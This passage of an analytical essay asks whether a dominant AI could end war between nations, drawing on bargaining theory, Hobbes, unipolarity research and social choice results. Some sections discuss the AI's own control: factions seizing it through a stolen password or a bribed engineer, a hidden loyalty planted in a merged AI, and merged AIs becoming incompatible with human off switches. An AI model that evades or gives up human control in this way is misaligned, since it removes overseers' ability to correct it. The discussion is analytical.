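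The size of the change matters. B prefers to fight because A is about to gain 30 points of strength and the two would lose only 20 between them in a war. If A's chance of winning were going to rise only to 0.75, B could still hope for as much as 35 and might wait. Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power like this cause all of the commitment problems that Fearon describes.

A could also try to prevent an attack by letting B have the whole prize while A is still weak. Fearon allows for this by treating the prize as a benefit that arrives in every period. Suppose each period is a year, the total is still worth 100, and A becomes stronger after one year and then offers B only the least it would accept without fighting. Fearon's formula implies that B would attack even if it could have the whole first year's benefit, provided it valued each year's benefit at more than 70% of the previous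 year's.

Germany's leaders had a similar fear about Russia in 1914. They expected Russia to grow stronger and to use its strength in the Balkans, where it could endanger their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but the promise would have been too hard to enforce to be worth making. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany's leaders more willing to risk war, but he doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself.

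An enforcer that nobody could resist would remove B's motive for starting a war. If it guaranteed the 60-40 split, B would keep its 40 however strong A became, which is more than the 30 it could expect from fighting now. A would also be better off, with 60 instead of the 50 it could expect from the war that B would otherwise start.

The same guarantee would help when a surprise attack is tempting. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can trust the other's promise not to.

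A dominant AI would also help when the thing in dispute would make whoever gets it stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use the islands to press them for more, and their refusal led to a war that both sides had wanted to avoid. A dominant AI could have let Stalin have the islands and made sure that he stopped there.

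But a ban on war would also change what each side could demand. A's claim to between 50 and 70 came entirely from what the two states could expect from fighting. That was their disagreement point, meaning what each would get without a deal. Once nobody can fight, A's army no longer supports its claim, and the disagreement point has to come from something else, such as existing borders or the AI's judgement. Weak states could gain a lot from this change, while strong ones might regard it as a defeat even if it kept the peace.

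### Prizes that cannot be split

Some disputes seem to leave no room for compromise, such as which prince should take a throne. Fearon thinks the impossibility of compromise explains few wars, because a state can usually compensate its rival with money or with concessions on another matter, and rivals can take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided costly wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over the Spanish throne, and probably nobody suggested that the two candidates alternate. Fearon attributes this to the politics of the time, since an alternating monarchy would have broken too many conventions to work.

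Powell goes further and argues that indivisible prizes are another commitment problem. War is itself a lottery, but one in which both sides suffer losses whoever wins. If A and B instead drew lots for the prize and A had a 60% chance of winning, A could expect 60 and B 40, which is 10 more for each than they could expect from war. They fight because nobody can make the loser of the draw accept the result.

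A dominant AI could enforce the result if rival believers drew lots for a holy site. But it is hard to imagine them agreeing to the draw, and enforcing the result would not persuade them that it was right. In such cases, the AI would stop the war but leave the dispute unsettled.

### The case for a common power

Thomas Hobbes made the classic argument for a common power in *Leviathan*, more than three centuries before Fearon, though he was thinking mainly of individuals. He observed that people are roughly equal in strength, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or with the help of others. So everyone can hope to win a quarrel, and nobody is safe.

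Hobbes names three causes of conflict: competition for things people want, distrust (which he calls "diffidence") and the desire for reputation (glory). Distrust makes even peaceful people dangerous, since the most reasonable way to be safe is to overpower others before they become a threat. Agreements alone do not help, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Hobbes's solution is for everyone to give up their right to govern themselves to one man or assembly, provided that everyone else does the same. This ruler is then powerful enough that fear keeps the peace.

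Hobbes's account of distrust resembles Fearon's commitment problem, and both writers conclude that someone is needed to enforce agreements. But Hobbes thought states needed a common power less than individuals do. He writes that kings have always stood in the "posture of gladiators", with their weapons pointed at one another and spies in one another's countries. Yet their rivalry does not cause the misery that individuals suffer without a government, because kings protect the work of their subjects.

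Anyone who wants to apply Hobbes's remedy to the whole world has to show that this has changed. Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that it has, since they could destroy everything the frontiers protect. They have also made states more equal in Hobbes's sense, as North Korea's arsenal shows.

Bostrom extends the case for a common power beyond war. Some problems may be impossible to solve while many independent powers exist, because no power will hold back unless the others do. He lists four that a singleton could solve:

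- Arms races, which waste resources even if no war follows and could end in extinction if they produce powerful enough weapons.
- A race to colonise space, in which the competitors would burn up resources that everyone could have shared. Bostrom takes this prediction from a model by the economist Robin Hanson.
- Extreme inequality, if one state, group or person gains a decisive technological advantage and uses it to harm everyone else or to seize enormous wealth.
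- Evolution in a bad direction, since competition may favour ways of life that nobody would choose. A singleton could change which ones succeed.

Powell finds that the cost of weapons can itself be a reason for war. A state may attack if deterring a rival forever would cost more than one attempt to eliminate the threat. With a reliable enforcer, neither state would need to pay for deterrence.

The danger of extreme inequality is an argument against some ways of creating a dominant AI. Bostrom thinks that a singleton formed before anyone had a decisive advantage could have shared the benefits more fairly. He also accepts that a state that gained such an advantage might form its own singleton, which would then impose inequality instead of removing it.

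### The struggle for control of the enforcer

The main objection to premise 3 is that control of a common authority would be a new thing to fight over. Whoever controlled a dominant AI could rewrite every split that it guaranteed. In the example, B would no longer need to fear A's army, but it would have good reason to fear that A's officials or engineers might gain influence over the AI. No higher enforcer could guarantee an agreement about who controlled the AI, so that agreement would have the same commitment problem.

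Most armed conflict now takes place inside states, which already have central authorities. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, counted 65 conflicts in 2025 that involved at least one government, only eight of them between states. SIPRI's *Global trends in armed conflict* reports six conflicts between states and also finds that most fighting was between governments and armed groups at home. Civil wars also tend to last longer. According to figures that Powell cites, 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, compared with six of the 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985.

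Powell shows that the logic of preventive war also explains many coups and civil wars. An army may demand concessions during a crisis, when the government is weak. But it knows that the government may withdraw them once the crisis has passed, so it seizes power while it can. According to Hobbes, civil war also results when many people think themselves wiser and better able to govern than the rest, and try to reform the state in different directions.

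The struggle could be especially unstable if it rewarded whoever moved first. Suppose A and B are now factions that share control of the AI. A would win 90% of the time if it tried to seize full control first and 30% of the time if B did, and each would still lose 10 in a struggle. A will hold back only if its peaceful share is at least 80, and B only if A's share is at most 40. No share satisfies both conditions, so under Fearon's assumptions no peaceful arrangement can last. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages between states have often been this large. Advantages between factions might well be larger if a stolen password or a bribed engineer were enough to redirect the AI.

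Supporters of a dominant AI can answer that governments with civil wars are not dominant in the relevant sense. Rebels fight because they have some hope of winning, or at least of surviving, and nobody could hope to defeat an irresistible AI. This is a good answer to the threat of rebellion but a poor one to the threat of a coup. People who attempt a coup want to take control of the state's power and do not need to defeat it, so a stronger AI would be worth more to them.

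Designers could try to make the AI impossible to redirect so that nobody could seize control of it, but then nobody could correct it if it went wrong. They could also limit it to a few tasks, such as preventing war. This would make it less worth seizing, but only if whoever seized it could not extend its powers.

A dominant AI could therefore remove the main reasons for war between states while giving people within and across those states a strong reason to fight over the AI. This might still be an improvement, because a contest among officials and engineers could kill far fewer people than a war between great powers. But the winner could gain much more power than any victor in history.

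### Has one superpower kept the peace?

The closest thing to a historical test is the period after the Cold War, when the United States had no equal. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that this arrangement was durable and peaceful, and that the main danger to it was American withdrawal from world affairs. His reasoning, which Monteiro quotes, was that no state would fight the United States for world leadership because none could hope to beat it. He also argued that the United States could calm rivalries among other important states, because whichever side it joined would win.

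Monteiro agrees that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one of them, but he expects other kinds of war. A state that falls out with the only great power has no other great power to turn to for protection. It therefore has a strong reason to build nuclear weapons, which the great power may go to war to prevent. The United States named Iraq, Iran and North Korea as an "axis of evil" and then invaded Iraq. In an interview that Monteiro cites, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz said that Iran and North Korea quickly learned from this that only nuclear weapons would deter the United States. If the great power withdraws to avoid such wars, other states may fight each other.

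The United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011, fighting over Kuwait and Kosovo and in Afghanistan and Iraq. The period makes up less than 10% of American history but more than a quarter of the country's time at war. Monteiro compares it with earlier periods by counting "great-power years", so a year with eight great powers counts as eight.

| Period | Great-power years | Share spent at war | New wars per great-power year |
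|---|---|---|---|
| Several great powers, 1816–1945 | 791 | 18% | 4.2% |
| Two great powers, 1946–1989 | 88 | 16% | 3.4% |
| One great power, 1990–2011 | 22 | 59% | 18.2% |

Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, called these figures a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan". He considered the period the most peaceful since the modern state system formed in the seventeenth century by almost any other measure, including the number of wars, the number of people killed and the size of armies relative to the economy. He added that well over 90% of the casualties and costs of America's wars since 1990 came from fighting insurgents in those two countries, after both had governments that accepted American help. But he praised Monteiro's theory and admitted that his own had covered only conflict among major powers and depended on the United States choosing to remain engaged.

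Monteiro's percentages also depend heavily on how many great powers there are. A year in which one great power is at war counts as one-eighth war if there are eight great powers, but as entirely war if there is only one. Counting how often wars began per calendar year gives a different result. In his data, wars involving a great power began about once every four years before 1945, once every 15 years during the Cold War and once every five or six years after it. By this measure, the world was more peaceful with one superpower than with several, but less peaceful than with two, though seven wars since 1945 are too few to prove much.

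The world has since become more violent. PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that published Rustad's study, reports that every year since 2013 has been more violent than almost every earlier year since the Cold War. There were eight conflicts between states in 2025, the most in any year since 1946. The increase in violence could support Wohlforth's view if American dominance has faded, or Monteiro's if it has lasted.

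The comparison with a dominant AI is limited because Monteiro's theory covers a superpower that some states can still resist, not a hegemon. States that disliked an irresistible AI could not arm against it, so the wars he describes would end quickly or never begin.

The American case shows that an enforcer has to be willing to act as well as able to. A dominant AI that ignored a regional war would help the victims no more than a superpower that stayed out of it. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan also show that defeating a government can be much easier than controlling the people it governed, so an AI that could stop any army might still need constant surveillance to stop insurgents.

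The American experience is a better guide to the period before an AI became irresistible, when it would be much stronger than its rivals but some of them could still hope to build a deterrent in time. Monteiro advises a lone superpower to show unusual restraint, so that weaker states feel less need to arm. But a promise of restraint from a state about to gain complete control would be another promise that nobody could enforce.

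## Can rival national values be combined into one objective?

An AI that could enforce any settlement between states would still need a way to choose one. Premise 4 is that it could weigh rival national values by a method that nations would accept. Economists have worked for decades on whether such a method exists, which is partly a mathematical question. They have found several methods, but each depends on an earlier choice, such as how much weight each nation gets, and that choice largely determines which nations the settlement favors.

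### Adding up what each nation wants

The simplest method is to score every outcome from each nation's point of view, multiply each score by a weight for that nation and choose the outcome with the highest total. The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for this method in 1955. His scores are utilities, numbers that describe how someone chooses between gambles. Suppose a nation gives its worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 10. If it considers a policy as good as a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst, the policy has a utility of 6.

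Harsanyi assumed that the parties and the group's decision-maker each rank gambles by average utility, and that the decision-maker follows the parties whenever they all agree. He proved that the decision-maker's utility must then be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. If every party is indifferent between two outcomes, the decision-maker must be too, so its utility can depend only on theirs. A coin toss between two outcomes must also be worth the average of the two, both to each party and to the decision-maker. Only a weighted sum meets both conditions, apart from an added constant that changes no decisions.

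Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how much weight each person gets. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* puts it this way: "everyone gets a vote, but some people's votes count more than others". An assumption that everyone counts equally is easy to add, but among nations this could mean giving equal weight to each state or to each person.

Suppose bloc A values policy P at 10 and policy Q at 0, while blocs B and C each value P at 0 and Q at 6. Bloc A has 1.4 billion people and produces 20% of the three blocs' combined output, bloc B has 0.8 billion people and produces 30%, and bloc C has 0.4 billion people and produces 50%.

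| Weights | Total for P | Total for Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for each bloc | 10 | 12 | Q |
| By population, in billions | 14 | 7.2 | P |
| By share of economic output | 2 | 4.8 | Q |

P wins whenever A has more than 37.5% of the total weight. A has a third of the weight if blocs count equally, 54% if they are weighted by population and 20% if they are weighted by economic size. International institutions use different weights for different purposes. Each state has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly, while votes in the International Monetary Fund largely follow economic size.

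The scores have a similar problem. A would make the same choices between gambles if its scale ran from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 10, but P's total under population weights would fall from 14 to 7, and Q would win with 7.2. Choosing a common scale for the blocs therefore amounts to choosing their weights.

It is also unclear what the scores measure. A government that dislikes risk may give a modest settlement a utility of 9 even if the settlement would do little for its people. *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* (Greaves, 2016) examines an objection of this kind by Amartya Sen and John Weymark. They accept that Harsanyi may have shown that overall good is a sum of such utilities, but deny that this justifies utilitarianism. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) defends Harsanyi. It begins with a utilitarian who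 judges outcomes that involve no risk by the sum of everyone's utilities, and shows that an observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must use a weighted version of that sum, though it does not determine the weights.

A very capable AI could estimate what each nation wants far better than any diplomat, and could predict what each policy would do. But this information would not determine how many votes a nation of 1.4 billion people should have. Someone would have to decide that, and if the AI did, the nations would need a reason to accept its opinion.

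### Voting with rankings alone

Nations might avoid the argument about scales by giving the AI only rankings. Suppose the three blocs have to decide whether to mine a disputed stretch of seabed jointly, divide it or leave it untouched.

- A prefers mining to division, and division to leaving it untouched.
- B prefers division to leaving it untouched, and that to joint mining.
- C prefers leaving it untouched to joint mining, and joint mining to division.

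Blocs A and C prefer mining to division, and A and B prefer division to leaving the seabed untouched. But B and C prefer leaving it untouched to mining. Whatever the AI chooses, two of the three blocs would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in the eighteenth century.

The AI could hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option in the second. But in this example, the option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the result. If mining faces division first, for instance, mining wins and then loses to leaving the seabed untouched.

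Kenneth Arrow, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, asked whether any other method would do better. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, he set five conditions for a method that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

- It can handle any combination of rankings.
- It always produces a ranking and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
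- No single party always gets its way.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how the parties rank those two.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five when there are at least three options and at least two parties.

Many methods do not satisfy the last condition. The Borda count, for example, gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it. Suppose three states prefer P to Q and two prefer Q to P. P wins by three points to two. Someone then proposes Q*, a slightly worse copy of Q that all five states rank just below Q. P now gets six points and Q gets seven, so Q wins even though no state has changed its mind about P and Q. A state could exploit this by proposing several versions of whatever it wanted.

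AI companies already use something close to the Borda count, mostly without intending to. They train models on human feedback by asking people which of two answers is better and fitting a score that predicts their choices. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this score ranks answers exactly as the Borda count would. The method favors answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. Critics find such answers bland, though that might be useful in settling disputes between nations. Adding near-copies of an answer can also change the ranking, and near-copies are common because language models can phrase one answer in many ways.

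*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) uses Arrow's theorem to argue that humanity has no coherent common objective for an advanced AI to follow. It allows one exception, the wish for humanity to survive, but treats this as a limit on what an AI may do rather than a goal to guide it. Arrow's theorem does not establish this claim, because it shows only that no method of combining rankings works for every possible set of them. The rankings people actually have may still be compatible. For example, if nations could all place their options along the same line, and each nation liked an option less the further it was from its favourite, majority voting would produce no cycles.

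Even a highly intelligent AI couldn't get round Arrow's proof, but it could avoid one of its assumptions. Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought it meaningless to compare the strength of different people's preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen and others concluded that good collective decisions need more information than rankings contain. Halpern and colleagues note that if each person makes a single choice between two options, a population that hardly cares can look the same as one split between two passionate halves. A peacemaker would need to know the difference, and two comparisons per person can reveal it under fairly mild assumptions. But the AI would still need a common scale to weigh one nation's strong feelings against another's.

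The dominant system could also draw lots. Halpern and colleagues describe "maximal lotteries", which set each option's odds so that no other option or lottery would do better in a majority vote on average. In the seabed dispute, each option would have a one-in-three chance. States might accept a lottery to settle a seabed dispute, but it is harder to imagine them accepting one over Taiwan.

### Would nations tell the truth?

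So far, the blocs have reported their wishes honestly, but in the seabed dispute A would do better to vote dishonestly. Suppose the first vote is between mining, A's favourite, and division, its second choice. If everyone votes honestly, the seabed stays untouched, which is A's worst outcome. If A votes for division instead, division wins the first vote and then beats leaving the seabed untouched.

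Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that this problem is general. If a method uses rankings, involves no chance and can produce at least three outcomes, either one party always gets its way or some party can sometimes gain by lying about its ranking. Scores are even easier to manipulate. With equal weights, A could have secured P by claiming to value it at 13 instead of 10.

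Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the theorem to AI training. They study a method meant to maximise the average welfare of the people who give feedback. They find that, in the worst case, one dishonest person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that nobody, including that person, cares about. Methods under which nobody can gain by lying also perform badly in the worst case. If k people give feedback, such a method can guarantee at most 1/k of the welfare that the best policy would achieve. That is a third for three blocs and about half of 1% for the 193 members of the United Nations. Real disputes might go much better than these worst cases.

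Kleine Buening and colleagues propose using medians to partly remove the incentive to lie. Suppose three blocs want tariffs of 2%, 5% and 9%. If the AI takes the average, the third bloc can claim to want 20% and get exactly the 9% it prefers. With the median, the tariff stays at 5% however much that bloc exaggerates. Their method removes most of the incentive to lie when there is enough data, but it works only if the AI can set each feature of its policy independently of the others. International disputes rarely allow this, because states trade concessions on one matter for gains on another.

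Another way to encourage honesty is a "random dictatorship", in which the AI picks one party by lot and does what that party wants, so nobody can gain by lying. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that a single AI model could achieve the same expected effects. But the method ignores compromises. Even if every nation's second choice were nearly as good as its first, a random dictatorship would still choose some nation's first choice.

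A dominant AI might not need to ask states what they want, because it could work this out from government documents and spending. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would not apply to an AI that knew everyone's preferences without relying on their reports. But governments that knew how the AI judged them would start to change their behavior to influence it. A state might station troops on a worthless island to make it seem important to them, or stir up public anger that was false at first and later became real. The AI would also need access to closely guarded government secrets, so it would probably have to be dominant before it could learn how to rule fairly.

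### Splitting the gains from a deal

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way for two sides to divide things without measuring their gains on a common scale. The starting point is what each side would get without a deal, called the disagreement point. The chosen deal is the one that maximises the product of their gains over that point.

In the earlier example, two states dispute a prize worth 100, and war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. If A receives x, A gains x − 50 and B gains (100 − x) − 30, so the AI maximises the product of these gains, (x − 50)(70 − x). The answer is x = 60, a 60-40 split in which each state gains 10. Doubling A's scale would double the product for every deal, so the best deal would stay the same. Nash's method therefore avoids the weighted sum's problem with scale. Nash showed that no other method ignores changes of scale, treats identical parties identically,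 never picks a deal when another would be better for both, and gives the same answer when options it didn't choose are removed.

Multiplying people's utilities, instead of adding them, favours equal outcomes. Halpern and colleagues compare an outcome worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The sums are equal, but for one person from each half, the product is 4 (2 × 2) in the first outcome and 3 (3 × 1) in the second.

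But this equality applies only to gains over the disagreement point. If A becomes stronger, so that war is worth 80 to A and 0 to B, Nash's method gives A 90 and B 10. Each side still gains 10 over war, but B loses three-quarters of its previous share because its army has fallen behind. The method reproduces the balance of power and splits equally whatever the two sides save by not fighting.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, explains why designers cannot ignore power. Two nations that might build an AI together would want its policy to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change could make one nation better off without making the other worse off. But a policy that serves one nation and disregards the other is also Pareto-optimal, and the neglected nation would never agree to it. The nations will not build a shared system if either expects to do worse with it than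 on its own.

A rule that gives more to powerful states also rewards attempts to gain power. Under Nash's formula, A's share rises by half a point for every point it adds to its own fallback or takes off B's. Before the deal, both states would have reason to arm and to threaten each other. They would also have reason to bluff, as Critch warns. If A convinced the AI that war was worth 60 points to A when it was really worth 50, A's share would rise from 60 to 65.

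Once war was impossible, the AI would have to choose the fallbacks itself. Setting both at zero would split the prize 50-50, while setting them at existing possessions would leave A with the 70 it already held and B with its 30. A state that expects to grow stronger would want to delay the agreement, while its rival would want to sign at once. If neither knew who would be ahead later, both might prefer to sign early, which is one argument for negotiating before anyone is close to dominance.

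### When nations expect different futures

Nations also disagree about what will happen. Critch and Russell (2017) show in *Servant of Many Masters* that such disagreement changes what a shared AI should do, even if the parties it serves have agreed on how much weight each of them gets.

In one example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet.

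A robot that maximised a fixed weighted sum could never carry out this plan. It would always cut the cake in half if each person had between a third and two-thirds of the weight, and it would always give everything to a person who had more than two-thirds. Critch and Russell prove that any Pareto-optimal policy must use each party's own beliefs to judge how good a decision is for that party, and must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to whatever the AI observes. If all the parties hold the same beliefs, the weights stay in the same proportion, and the result is Harsanyi's theorem.

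Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights. When the cake turns out to be red, Alice's weight is multiplied by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so her weight is now nine times his. If the same thing happened with a second cake, her weight would be 81 times his.

Two nations might make a similar bet about which of their economic systems will grow faster. Both would sign because each would expect to win. But the loser would then live under an AI that barely considered its interests, and would want to leave or renegotiate the agreement. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts help only if the parties still uphold them after the bets are settled. This is another commitment problem, and by then the loser's government might consist of people who never agreed to the bet. A dominant AI could force the losing nation to stay, but that nation would have little reason left to accept the AI's rule.

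The bet looks even worse once the cake has arrived, because one person has 30 and the other has nothing, while an even split would have produced a total of 40. Both parties expected to gain only because at least one of them was wrong. There is also no obvious reason to give a nation's children less weight because its economists made bad forecasts. Critch calls this shift in priorities a little counterintuitive, but points out that parties who refuse it give up a deal they would both prefer when they sign.

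A very capable AI could help most by reducing differences in belief. The theorem assumes that the parties know one another's beliefs and don't want to revise them. An AI that gathered evidence and explained it to both sides might remove much of their disagreement before they signed, and then fixed weights would be good enough. Critch also suggests that a party could trade useful information for more weight. Some disagreements would survive, such as whether a holy book is true, and there may never be an observation both sides accept that settles them.

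Critch and Russell hope that this kind of work will make shared AI more attractive than separate systems, because nations that cannot agree on what a joint AI should do may race to build their own. Their result gives nations a reason to consider sharing but does not establish what the initial weights should be.

### Rival AIs that merge

If several AI powers emerged, their systems might work out a common objective by themselves. In *trade or merge?* (2008), the computer engineer Wei Dai compares them to two companies that want to work together. The companies can trade, but then they have to bargain, enforce contracts and guess what the other is hiding. Or they can merge, but then managers may keep serving themselves instead of the owners. Two AIs could avoid most of these problems by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utilities and giving it everything they own. Dai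 suggests that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

Merging rival AIs into one system appeals to supporters of a dominant AI because nobody has to win a race or a war. The merged system would serve every party's goals to some degree, which an AI built by one party probably would not. The original AIs would still have to agree on how much weight to give each party's goals, so they would face the same bargaining problem as the nations.

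Each side would also need to verify that the new AI pursued the agreed objective, that the other side had not hidden a loyalty in it, and that the other side had handed over all its weapons, computers and copies of itself. Dai thinks it would be much easier to check a new AI while it is being built than to find out what code an existing one is running. To discourage cheating, the builders could program the new AI to serve only A's original goals if B failed to hand over its resources, and only B's if A failed to. But this works only if the new AI can detect the failure, and a state that gave up 95% of its computers might keep the other 5% secret. The checks would be harder still with current AI systems, because an inspector cannot simply read a trained system's goals in its code.

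AIs that could not merge might rewrite themselves to share one objective while a trusted third party checked the changes. Dai points out that this process could stop when only two groups remain, because nobody would be left to check the changes. A world with two leading AI powers would have this problem from the start.

Merging goals by averaging them can also fail when both sides are honest. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagines one AI that wants to turn at least 60% of the universe into paperclips and another that wants the same for staples. A merged AI that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed and ignore the other. The AI with the less likely goal would foresee this and refuse to merge. It might agree to a fair coin toss, but an AI that maximises a weighted sum never rates a coin toss above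 both of its possible outcomes. The two AIs would therefore have to toss the coin before they built the merged one.

Dai's other example anticipates the result about the cake. Two AIs find a locked safe whose contents each values at 3. A single attempt to open it costs a dollar, which each could otherwise spend on something worth 2. Each is 90% sure of a different combination, so each expects 2.7 from trying its own. Both AIs would rather stay separate, because a merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 from an attempt and try neither.

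Even a successful merger might be bad for people. Robin Hanson has argued that humans could live safely among far more capable machines if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* replies that AIs able to merge would not need laws for that purpose. People's safety would then depend on how much weight the merged objective gave them.

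The essay also argues that merging conflicts with human control. If people can shut an AI down or change its goals, it seemingly cannot merge with an AI that they do not control in the same way, because the merged system could not both obey them and be free of them. A government that kept an off switch might therefore prevent its AI from joining the others. If merged systems were more powerful than separate ones, the government would face pressure to give up the switch.

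## Would nations converge, compromise or still disagree?

Even a fair way of weighing national values may not bring lasting peace if the nations that lose out reject the result. They might accept it because they come to agree with it, or because they receive something they want more. They might also still disagree but recognise the AI's right to decide.

### What people would want if they knew more

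In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should follow what people would want if they were wiser, instead of what they say they want now. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this should recognise that Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky applies the same idea to all of humanity and to moral questions. The AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act where those predicted wishes agreed.

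Agreement in this sense depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and confused preference held by 60%. Preventing something should also take less agreement than making it happen. If people's predicted wishes are too chaotic, the AI should stop, visibly and safely, instead of guessing.

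Yudkowsky wanted to give people no reason to fight over the AI. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are careful enough to fear their own mistakes, and who ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew building a superintelligence. The American would ignore advice to obey the Qur'an, so the best they could do is tell him to distrust his present opinions and follow what he and everyone else would think if they were wiser. They would then have to follow the same advice themselves. They could accept this because they expect wiser people to embrace Islam, while the American expects something quite different.

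As in the bet between two nations over economic growth, each side signs because it expects to win. Afterwards the loser could easily claim that the AI had predicted wrongly, and nobody could check by asking the wiser people, since they do not exist. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. But he points out that many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, so a judge's horror would not prove that the AI was wrong.

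### Would reflection bring nations together?

Yudkowsky's method can settle a dispute between nations only if their people's wishes would converge. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill examine whether people would come to share the correct moral view and act on it.

There is some reason to hope that nations would converge. Nearly everyone already values health, wealth and the freedom to run their own life. Many moral disputes are also partly about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and a very capable AI could help them find out who is right. Values also seem to be moving in one direction. The World Values Survey finds that as societies industrialise and then develop knowledge-based economies, their values become more secular and people care more about expressing themselves.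 Most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that today's agreement is weak evidence of future convergence. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people may stop agreeing once they have plenty of both and must decide what to do with them. Some of today's agreement also came from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, the world might have converged on more authoritarian values. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more, just as two people who set out from the same spot may be close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

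Whether more reflection would help nations agree depends partly on what morality is. If moral realism is correct, some moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks, and sufficiently clever people might all discover them. But these truths might be strange and demanding. If believing a moral truth automatically motivates people to act on it, they may prefer not to learn it. If it does not, they may accept the truth and carry on as before, as when a government admits that its neighbour has the better claim to a province but keeps the province anyway.

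Moral anti-realists deny that such truths exist. On their view, an AI could still help people correct factual mistakes and contradictions, but people would have to decide which intuitions to keep, how much to value simple principles and how far to move from their original opinions. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why people who started with different views and made these choices differently should end up agreeing. AI advisers might even increase their disagreement. Politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook, and a government could tell its AI to reason only within the national religion.

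*Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that evolution could lead different agents to similar values even if moral realism is false, because certain values help any agent to flourish. This might explain why societies everywhere value cooperation, but people who cooperate well within their own country can still fight those in another.

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome...* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues reject the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", their name for the assumption that rational people would agree if they had enough time and information. They cite studies in which people still disagreed after getting more education, information and time to think. Those studies cannot show whether people would agree after centuries of reflection with a superintelligent adviser, but a peace that depended on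 such reflection would come too late for anyone now alive.

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of the future's potential value, and they assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve it. Peace requires much less agreement. Two nations can disagree forever about the ideal society and still agree not to invade each other. The arguments against convergence are therefore strong objections to an AI that runs the world according to one moral vision, but much weaker objections to one that needs agreement on only a few rules.

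### How moral trade works

Nations that will never agree may still be able to make deals. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In one example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul cares most about poverty. Victoria promises to give 1% of her income to the poor if Paul stops eating meat. Each helps the cause the other cares about most, and both think the world is better as a result. Even people on opposite sides of an issue can trade. If one person plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control and another plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against it, they can both give the money to Oxfam instead.

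Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to control the first AI with human-level general ability. The winner will be able to impose its values on everyone. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if this means eliminating most wild habitats. Victory is worth 100 to either side and defeat is worth 0. Each side has a 50% chance of winning, so its expected value is 50.

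They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals while preserving some of every species, starting with the animals the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals do not depend on. If each side values this deal at 60% of a complete victory, each gets 60 for certain instead of an expected 50. Tomasik's numbers are illustrative, but similar gains are possible whenever each side can give up things that matter more to its rival than to itself.

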